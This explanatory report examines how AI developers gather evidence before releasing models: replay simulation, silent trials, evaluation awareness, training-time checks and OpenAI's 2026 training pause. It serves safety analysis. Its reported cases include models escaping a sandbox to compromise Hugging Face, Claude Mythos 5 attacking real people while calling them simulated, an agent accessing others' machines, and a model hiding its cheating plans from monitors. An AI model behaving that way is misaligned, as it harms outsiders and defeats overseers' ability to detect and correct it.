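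Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that every rate would stay as it was with GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely moved, which makes a guess of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair defence, since large changes are the most important ones to catch before release. But a team about to release a model doesn't know which behaviours will change, so it can't tell which forecasts to trust.

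The forecasts in the table are weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have known when it had to decide whether to release GPT-5.4, because they were registered after the release. OpenAI had registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the results, it made the simulation more realistic and registered the second set, which the table shows. The first set did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The second did beat the hard prompts, but part of that advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected an error in the comparison.

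The automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one success so far. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before the model's release if OpenAI had been running the search then.

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still mean 5,000 failures in every billion. Past conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a new feature exists. For both reasons, OpenAI keeps its targeted tests and red teams.

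Agents are harder to replay because they edit files and send requests that have real effects. If the candidate acts on live systems, the test can cause the damage it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the response to each action. When the simulator had little help, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator got the original session, a copy of the code, past responses and read-only access to outside services. OpenAI used roughly 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, so the method can also provide evidence before internal deployment.

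Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using public conversations instead. The proposal was tested on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from the public data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. Outsiders can use estimates this accurate to question a developer's figures, but not to replace them.

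### Silent running beside a live service

In a silent trial, the new system receives live inputs and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Hospitals use such trials before they let software influence care.

A hospital group is considering software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software caught 85% of cases in records from earlier years. The hospitals run it for eight weeks on the live records of 10,000 patients and write its alerts to a log that doctors and nurses can't see. Researchers then compare the log with what happened to each patient.

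Of the 10,000 patients, 200 developed sepsis. The software flagged 900 patients, including 130 of the 200, so it caught 65% of cases. For 40 of those 130, the alert came after doctors had already begun treatment. The software therefore gave a useful warning in 90 of the 200 cases, or 45%. Staff would have received about 16 alerts a day, and six out of seven would have been false alarms.

The researchers trace much of the shortfall to blood test results, which the stored records date to when a nurse took the sample. On a live ward, the result arrives two hours later, when the laboratory has finished. The software had done well on old records partly because it used results before any doctor could have seen them. No test on those records would have revealed this, because the records themselves contained the error.

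The trial cannot show what staff would do with the alerts. They might respond quickly or learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong. The trial may also count some correct warnings as false alarms. If a doctor independently noticed an infection and treated it early, the treatment may have prevented sepsis, and the software's warning would be logged as a mistake.

Secrecy also creates an ethical problem, because the log may contain a correct warning about a patient nobody is treating. The hospitals have to decide beforehand whether someone will check the log in time to help. If someone does, the trial is no longer completely silent, and its results are harder to interpret.

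AI developers can do the same with a chat assistant by sending a copy of each live message to the candidate and storing its answer. Unlike replay, this uses current questions and the real service, which would avoid some of the differences that spoiled OpenAI's forecasts. It costs more because the company pays for two answers and users see only one. As with replay, the user's next message responds to the old model's answer, so the test doesn't show how a conversation with the candidate would develop. It could therefore miss a model that gradually draws a user into dependence, since each answer might look harmless on its own.

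An agent in a silent trial can't carry out its actions. At some point the developer has to let real people use the system, usually through a staged release.

### When the model recognises the test

All of this evidence rests on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

Current models can easily recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

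A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. In the same study, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

In newer models, awareness of a test seems to affect choices more often. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found a link between such awareness and a choice the model made in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour. The objection is sound. A model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test is much more worrying than one that only words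 its refusal differently, and the 43% could include both.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of the fear that models behave well only when they think someone is checking.

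An experiment suggests a reason. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description moved the score substantially in the opposite direction from an incorrect one, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. An agent might, for example, mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and push past a warning that it would have respected in an employee's real project.

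Evaluation awareness can therefore cause false holds as well as false releases. If agents misread a test as a challenge to finish at any cost, a developer may hold back a model that would have behaved acceptably with users. The same experiment also suggests a risk of false releases, because a model that correctly guesses what a safety test measures may score better than its behavior with users would justify, and models will presumably get better at guessing.

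Developers should be slow to excuse bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a test. In July 2026, while AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

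The most direct remedy is to make tests look like real use. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is also starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which would let a gate account for that gap. Anthropic tries to make awareness of testing matter less. In the document that describes Claude's intended character, it asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

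Companies combine several sources of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation, and adversarial audits. In November the research group Transluce agreed to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks to assess how well the company's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

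Realistic tests are easiest to build from ordinary conversations, where realism matters least. These conversations are plentiful, and OpenAI can replay hundreds of thousands of them. The situations that most worry safety researchers, such as an agent finding the passwords to a power grid, almost never appear in the logs. Testers have to invent them, and a capable model may recognize an invented scenario as a test.

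## How requirements move checks earlier in development

Testing the finished model gives the best evidence of how it will behave, but by then the developer has paid to train it. OpenAI, for example, had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided in September 2026 not to release it. A team whose model must pass strict tests before release therefore has a reason to run those tests earlier, on unfinished versions, when a failure would waste less money. METR found that company safety policies typically call for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

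Early checks can also prevent harm that occurs before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A check at release, however thorough, would have come too late to prevent this.

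### Following one requirement backwards

Under the invented self-harm requirement for a chat assistant, clinicians at the limited-release gate on day 10 grade the candidate's answers to 2,000 stored conversations and allow at most two bad answers. At two minutes an answer, grading takes about 67 hours of clinicians' time, which is too much for every small change. Earlier versions of the test have to take less of their time, and they predict the gate result less reliably.

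| When | Earlier version of the test | What it can predict | What it can't predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before internal deployment | An AI grader reads all 2,000 answers, and clinicians read those it flags | Whether the candidate will pass the clinicians' test, apart from failures the grader misses | How the model behaves when staff give it access to their systems |
| During training | 500 conversations with each saved copy of the model | Whether a fault is appearing or growing | What the rest of the training will add or remove |
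| On every change to data, code or standing instructions | 200 conversations | Whether the change has badly broken something | Rare failures, and the effect of combining changes |
| Before the main training run | A small model trained on the same data | Whether the data teach an obvious bad habit | Behaviour that appears only in larger models |

The test before internal deployment uses the finished candidate, so it should predict the clinicians' verdict well. But self-harm is the wrong risk to test for at that stage, because employees rarely ask their company's model about it. They have the model work on code and servers, where the main danger is that it does something without permission.

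In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mistake with driverless cars. California collected reports of test drives in which the automated system disengaged. These figures can't reliably rank the companies, though they appear to, because one company may have tested on much harder roads than another. Lin and colleagues recommend specifying the ability, conditions and comparison a measurement must cover before anyone treats it as evidence. A team that moves a test to an earlier gate should do the same.

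The 200-conversation test takes minutes, but it reliably catches only large increases in the failure rate. The final gate allows a failure rate of about 0.1%. A version that fails ten times as often has a 13% chance of getting through 200 conversations without a bad answer, and one that fails three times as often has a 55% chance. The test also examines each change alone, whereas OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

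Results from checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are harder to interpret. Early in training, a language model only continues text, so if a tester types in a message from a distressed user, the model may write more of the message instead of replying. Developers can briefly train the checkpoint as an assistant before testing it, but the finished model will have had much more of this training.

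How much a team can learn from a checkpoint also depends on whether the test measures a capability or a behaviour. Models don't usually lose major abilities as training continues, so if a checkpoint can break into a well-defended network, the finished model probably can too. A checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence that the finished model will fail, because the model may still learn how. Bad behaviour is less permanent, so a team that abandons a run because an early checkpoint gives dangerous answers may be discarding a model that safety training would have fixed.

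Tests can also be too far apart to catch a dangerous ability early. OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective compute used in training doubled. The last doubling uses as much compute as all the training before it, so a dangerous ability that emerges just after the halfway test could go unnoticed for the second half of the run.

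### Whether late faults cost more to fix

The usual argument for early checks comes from software engineering. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during design, though they put the ratio nearer 5 for small, non-critical systems. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues tested whether faults take more effort to fix later, using records from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014. They found that delay did not consistently or substantially increase the effort, though it may do so in some kinds of project.

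All the teams in the study used the same disciplined method, the Team Software Process, so less organised teams may have more trouble with late faults. The study also measured developers' effort rather than damage to customers, which can be large even when a fault takes ten minutes to fix. Still, it is good evidence against assuming a ratio of 100 whenever someone proposes an early test.

Some faults in AI products resemble the ones in that study. If a standing instruction makes an assistant rude, an engineer can rewrite it as quickly on day 24 as on day 3, although some tests will have to run again. But a fault in the trained model takes longer to fix the later it is found, because later training builds on it. Suppose a model starts learning to lie because of a flawed reward on day 15 of a 60-day run. If the team notices on day 20, it can return to the checkpoint from day 14 and lose six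 days of training. If it notices on day 60, it loses 46 days. Correcting the reward may take an hour in either case, so the extra delay comes entirely from repeating the training.

An early check also has to avoid too many false alarms. Suppose one 60-day run in five has a fault that forces a complete restart, and the only test comes at the end. The developer then loses an average of 12 days per run. A check on day 20 that catches 70% of the faults reduces this loss to 6.4 days, a saving of 5.6. If the check also wrongly flags 10% of sound runs and the team restarts them, the saving falls by 1.6 days, and at a false-alarm rate of 35% it falls to zero.

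### OpenAI's 2026 pause

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI applied much stricter requirements to training itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several overlapping stoppages. Immediately after the incident, the company paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

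On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra, later called GPT-6 Astra, had Critical hacking ability. It slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests supported the early warning, and OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The early result had given OpenAI 25 extra days to prepare.

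OpenAI's framework still lacked a standard for Critical safeguards, so the company had to write new security rules in the same weeks that it decided which Astra work could continue under them.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, had red teams attack them, and extended its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and denied that they were simply a reaction to Hugging Face.

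OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Before starting it, the company would do smaller runs, test how those models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These conditions were the parts of the pause most like an evidence requirement, but OpenAI did not specify in the announcement how much evidence would be enough. Many workloads involving Astra or hacking had also not yet moved to more secure systems, and safety and alignment research would move first.

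OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, when the model is at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an unclear alarm is enough to stop a run in progress.

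OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference is the computing a model uses to produce its output, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model attempts so many tasks. If inference accounts for 70% of a run's computing, monitoring adds 14% to the run's total. With a fixed number of chips, a 50-day run would then take 57 days.

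Anthropic at first said it didn't need a similar pause because its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that, within two weeks of saying this, Anthropic had announced its own training pause and an outside review with METR of its incidents.

OpenAI soon had to stop again. In September a research model got limited access to the internet through a mistake in how its environment was set up, and the company paused training of its most capable models (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 23 October it announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring internet access for frontier training (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

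The September incident strengthens the case of critics who questioned the first restart, because it showed that the August improvements had left at least one gap. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the company's nonprofit must answer for how it handled the incident, including how quickly it resumed work after "partial remediation". A complete ban on internet access is cruder than judging which connections are safe, but easier to check. However, it prevents models from practising on the live web during training.

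### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for making this evidence more formal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The traditional safety cases that Feakins and colleagues describe concern deployment, whereas safety cases for training would concern a research cluster. The people at risk may include outsiders who have never used the model, as Hugging Face found.

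Bu Shuqing summarises the guidelines for a Chinese financial news site in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. In the safety case, developers must explain how they discourage misalignment, contain the model and monitor it. They should review the training data, fix tasks on which a model could cheat, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, which is safer than the August rule because it works even if everyone is asleep.

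A colleague then looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, can only advise on a release.

Giving each reviewer a veto stops more flawed runs, but also more sound ones. If three reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one will object to 94% of flawed runs. But if each also wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, independently of the others, together they will stop 27% of them. Both figures would be lower in practice, because reviewers who read the same documents will often agree.

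Bu adds that the senior leader in charge of a run is responsible for its safety case, and that safety counts in performance reviews. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. One difficulty is that the model doesn't exist yet when the training run starts. A red team can attack the sandbox beforehand, and engineers can check whether the monitors detect staged misbehaviour, but the claim that training will produce an aligned model is a forecast. The safety case should therefore hold even if that forecast is wrong.

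### Gates on internal deployment

Employees usually get a model before the public does and often give it more access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access.

Past failures can provide a realistic test for this gate. After OpenAI suspended internal access to its model for long-running tasks, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of those missed cases, the model noticed a resource was unavailable, logged in to other machines without good reason, and tried and failed to reach some that belonged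 to other employees. The replay was a sensible check, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure because the safeguards were a response to failures like these.

Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews in September 2025 to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic also waits 14 days before a new model works on its successor, but this wait doesn't depend on test results. These internal requirements come mainly from company policy. The framework that OpenAI wrote to meet European and Californian law covers internal use only when a model might get around oversight.

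### Limits that every developer would share

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, and OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position. In November 2026 it proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise them as confidence in safety grows. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or what a developer has to do to pass the check, the two points on which rivals are most likely to disagree.

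OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

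Developers can measure perplexity at any checkpoint and forecast it fairly well from the amount of training, so they would know in advance when they were approaching a limit. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

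### When tests become training targets

A team risks gaming any test it runs repeatedly during development, even if nobody means to cheat. OpenAI uses what it learns from evaluations to inform training. This is a reasonable way to fix faults, but the model may learn to pass a test and still have the fault the test was meant to detect.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports this problem in experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a behavioural test improved its score on that test, but not its results on separate audits. A gate that relied on the test would have recorded progress that didn't carry over to other situations. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas was more promising. It cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the model had practised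 giving advice, not acting in dilemmas itself.

Even a team that never trains on the test can distort the result by using it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose each of 20 checkpoints gives a bad answer 3% of the time. On 300 test cases, each should fail about nine, but if their results vary independently, the luckiest will typically fail only about four. A team that picks this checkpoint and reports its score will claim a failure rate of about 1.3%, less than half the real one.

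Monitoring can become a target in the same way. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalising a model for revealing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat could teach it to hide the plan and keep cheating. A developer that uses its monitor's alarms as a training signal may therefore get fewer alarms while the monitor becomes less able to detect misbehaviour.

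The usual remedy is for the training team to use one set of test cases during development while a separate group keeps another set for the final gate. If the candidate does much better on the training team's cases, it has probably overfit to them.

Held-back tests make the evidence more work to produce. If the company splits its 2,000 self-harm conversations in half, a clean result on the held-back 1,000 can only show a failure rate below 0.3%, compared with 0.15% for the full set. Writing another 1,000 conversations would avoid this but take 250 hours, at 15 minutes each. Fixing faults also takes longer, because the training team can't see which conversations the model failed. If the group shows them, it has to write replacements. Even without seeing them, a team that submits one candidate after another gradually learns what passes, and may pass by luck.

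Held-back cases also give limited protection if they closely resemble the open ones, because a model that has learned the pattern will pass both. Audits that test for the same fault in a different way are harder to learn, and outsiders are well placed to design them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. But skilled auditors are scarce, and a developer can't wait for them at every checkpoint, so most early checks will still use tests that the training team knows well.

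## What the requirements cost in iteration speed

The invented chat-assistant update from the first section took 26 days to reach all users, and gathering evidence took 24 of those days. That time includes running tests and waiting for reviewers. If a candidate fails, repairing and retesting it takes more time. The company also pays for compute and staff, and it waits longer to learn what users think of the update.

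A staged release lets the company learn from users sooner. The A/B test gave the update to 2% of users on day 10, two weeks before the general release. The effect of the remaining delay depends on whether the team waits for the results before starting its next release. A team that waits can complete about 14 releases a year if each takes 26 days, compared with 30 if each takes 12. A team that starts a new candidate every ten days, while earlier ones are still in testing, releases more often. But it will have started two more candidates before the first reaches everyone, and all three may contain a fault that only users would notice.

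Spending more money can reduce some of the delay. Twice as many clinicians can grade the same answers in half the days. An A/B test can also finish sooner if it includes 4% of users instead of 2%, but that exposes twice as many people to an unproven version.

### Getting through one gate

Suppose each round of testing takes t days, a candidate passes with probability q, and each failure leads to w days of rework. If q stays the same from round to round, the candidate needs 1/q rounds on average. All but the last end in failure, so the average number of failures is (1 − q)/q, and the expected time through the gate is:

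t/q + w(1 − q)/q

If each round of testing takes five days, each failure adds seven days of rework, and a candidate has a 50% chance of passing each round, the average time to pass is 17 days. Raising the chance of passing to 80% cuts the average to 8 days. Halving the testing time instead cuts it only to 12. A team whose candidates often fail may therefore gain more from finding out why they fail than from speeding up its tests.

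The time a candidate takes also varies widely around the average. At a 50% pass rate, one candidate in eight fails three times in a row and takes at least 41 days, which makes it hard to commit to a launch date.

False holds add a lot of time for the same reason. A gate with twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, passes a sound candidate only 36% of the time. If the team does a week of rework after each failure, the expected time to pass is about 26 days. With a 5% false alarm rate for the whole gate, it would be under 6 days, about three weeks less.

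A company can also raise q by lowering the bar, which gains speed but lets through more false releases. The formula gives the same result whether q rises for this reason or because the candidates improved, so lead time alone is a poor way to judge a gate.

Waiting for reviewers adds to t, and the wait grows quickly as reviewers run out of spare time. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a board that can handle 10 requests a week and receives 8 takes an average of half a week from submission to decision. If it receives 9.5, an increase of less than 20%, the average quadruples to two weeks. Above 10 a week, the queue grows without limit.

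The FDA's 90-day review target for most medical devices excludes the time makers take to answer questions, so a review could meet the target and still last 270 days. Because patients also wait during those pauses, calendar days are a better measure of the delay than official review times.

### Why releases become larger and rarer

Some of the work a gate requires is the same however much has changed. Clinicians take about 67 hours to grade 2,000 answers, whether the candidate contains one change or thirty. A team that has to repeat this work for every release has a reason to release several changes together.

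Let F be the fixed cost of a release, r the number of changes the team finishes per day, and h the cost of keeping one finished change from users for a day. If the team releases every T days, each change waits T/2 days on average. The daily cost is then F/T for the gate plus hrT/2 for the waiting, and the total is lowest when:

T = √(2F/(hr))

If a round of testing costs $80,000, the team finishes two changes a day, and each day of waiting costs $400 per change, the best interval is 14 days. Each release then contains about 28 changes. Cutting the cost of a round to $20,000 halves the interval to 7 days and the release to 14 changes. The best interval grows with the square root of the fixed cost, so the team has to remove three-quarters of that cost to release twice as often.

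The cost of a day's delay is hard to estimate, but the formula works with rough estimates. A team that releases half as often as it should has costs only 25% above the minimum.

The formula doesn't include the length of the test. If the team can test several candidates at once, a longer test delays every change by the same amount and doesn't change the best interval. If it can test only one at a time, it can't release more often than once per test.

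For a frontier model, training is often a larger fixed cost than the gate. If training costs $2 million and the gate adds $80,000, the gate lengthens the best interval by only 2%. The effect should be much greater for cheap changes, such as an edit to an assistant's standing instructions, because the gate may make up nearly all of the fixed cost.

Larger releases are also more likely to fail, and one faulty change delays all the others in the release. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault that the gate catches, a release of 14 changes passes 75% of the time and one of 28 passes 57% of the time. If testing takes five days and rework takes seven, the expected time through the gate is about 9 days for the smaller release and about 14 for the larger one.

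Finding the cause of a problem also takes longer when a release contains more changes. Two changes can be harmless separately but cause a problem together, as may have happened in OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Engineers looking for such a pair have 91 to consider in a release of 14 changes and 378 in a release of 28. They can remove a change from ordinary software and rerun the tests in minutes, but removing one from a model may mean repeating part of the training.

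The DORA research programme warns that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which lengthen lead times and enlarge the next release, making another failure more likely.

### Outside approval in ordinary software

In *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA tested part of this argument by surveying nearly 1,000 people who work in or closely with software teams. Respondents described how their organisations approve changes and how they performed on DORA's four measures of software delivery. DORA used those measures to sort teams into elite, high, medium and low performers. The low performers typically released between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of their releases caused problems that needed fixing. The elite teams released several times a day, and 0–15% of their releases caused such problems.

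DORA found that respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the low-performing group if their organisation required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate, although preventing failures is the main purpose of such approval. The data also supported the hypothesis that more approvals lead to slower, larger releases, which in turn lead to more failures.

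By contrast, respondents who knew which steps a change had to go through, and were confident of getting it approved in good time, were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group. DORA also found no effect of industry on performance except in retail, so close regulation alone did not make teams in finance and government perform worse.

The figure of 2.6 partly reflects how low performers are defined. Two of the four defining measures are of speed, so a process that delays releases puts teams in that group almost by definition. The finding about failure rates is more informative, but the survey took place at a single point in time and can't establish whether the approvals or the failures came first. If organisations add approvals after failures, as DORA says they do, teams with formal approval would have more failures even if the approvals helped.

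The sample is another weakness. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably favoured organisations familiar with DevOps, an approach to software that encourages frequent releases and light approval. Companies with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. DORA suggests that heavy processes and tightly connected systems may be the reasons, but their effects are hard to separate.

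DZone's *More Harm Than Good?* objects to relying on people's opinions of their own work. If a survey asked people whether they were smart and whether they exercised often, those with a high opinion of themselves would tend to say yes to both, so the answers would be correlated even if exercise had no effect on intelligence. Similarly, respondents who are proud of their team may report both a clear process and few failures.

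Company records avoid that problem. In *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their systems in 2019. Its main figures come from 23 firms. About 1.6% of changes caused an incident, and firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, even though they usually received more scrutiny. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

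A board with a high approval rate can still be useful, because teams may prepare more carefully when they know they will have to defend their work. But if the board never rejects a change, it helps only through that preparation or the conditions it attaches, and every change still has to wait for its decision.

Emergency changes offer a rough comparison, since firms rush them through with only some of the usual checks. They caused a new incident 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than other changes. This suggests the missing checks were not preventing many failures, though staff may take more care in an emergency. The FCA also points out that an incident is often already open when an emergency change goes in, so a further problem may not count as a new one.

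Other findings from the same review favour governance. Firms whose arrangements for overseeing changes were more than a year old had fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. Firms that did more of their work in the DevOps style had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA considered the sample too small to be conclusive. Firms that released often also tended to have newer technology, which is easier to change safely. The records therefore support small releases more strongly than abolishing approval.

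Neither source measures the harms that safety frameworks address. In a survey of routine failures, a change advisory board that prevented one catastrophe every ten years would seem to slow releases with no benefit. A bank also usually notices quickly when a payment system stops working, whereas a model could deceive its users for weeks before anyone noticed. The software evidence is therefore a better guide to how much approval slows releases than to how much harm it would prevent for a powerful model.

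### When AI writes code faster than people can review it

Code review is a small evidence requirement. Someone other than the author has to read each change before it goes live. AI has greatly increased the number of changes without a matching increase in reviewers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, the total number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

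| Share of code changes with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. So the company handled most of the extra work by reviewing each change less closely. Its official measure of success, merged changes per engineer, captured the increase in output but not the reduced scrutiny.

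Reviews also became slower. After the target was set, changes the company labelled AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the cause was limited reviewing capacity rather than poorer code.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a larger slowdown in data from the software analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time rose by 91%. The average change was also 154% larger, which probably explains much of the difference from the 20% that He and colleagues found after adjusting for size.

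Lighter scrutiny extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter and found that human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines of code had fallen by roughly half since early 2024. Comments declined on changes with and without visible signs of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

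Automated reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem yet. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers' use of AI for review was related to how much difficulty they had with the volume of work, and the results do not support the idea that AI review removes that difficulty. Interviews suggest that people may turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded, which would make the tools look less helpful than they are.

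A release gate for a model could run into the same shortage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If that output leads to more candidates, the clinicians, red teams and senior reviewers will have more to review. The company can then hire more of them, let the queue grow or accept less careful reviews. Less careful reviews are the hardest to detect from outside, because the requirement stays the same on paper and lead time doesn't rise.

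### Whether preventing rollbacks makes up for the delay

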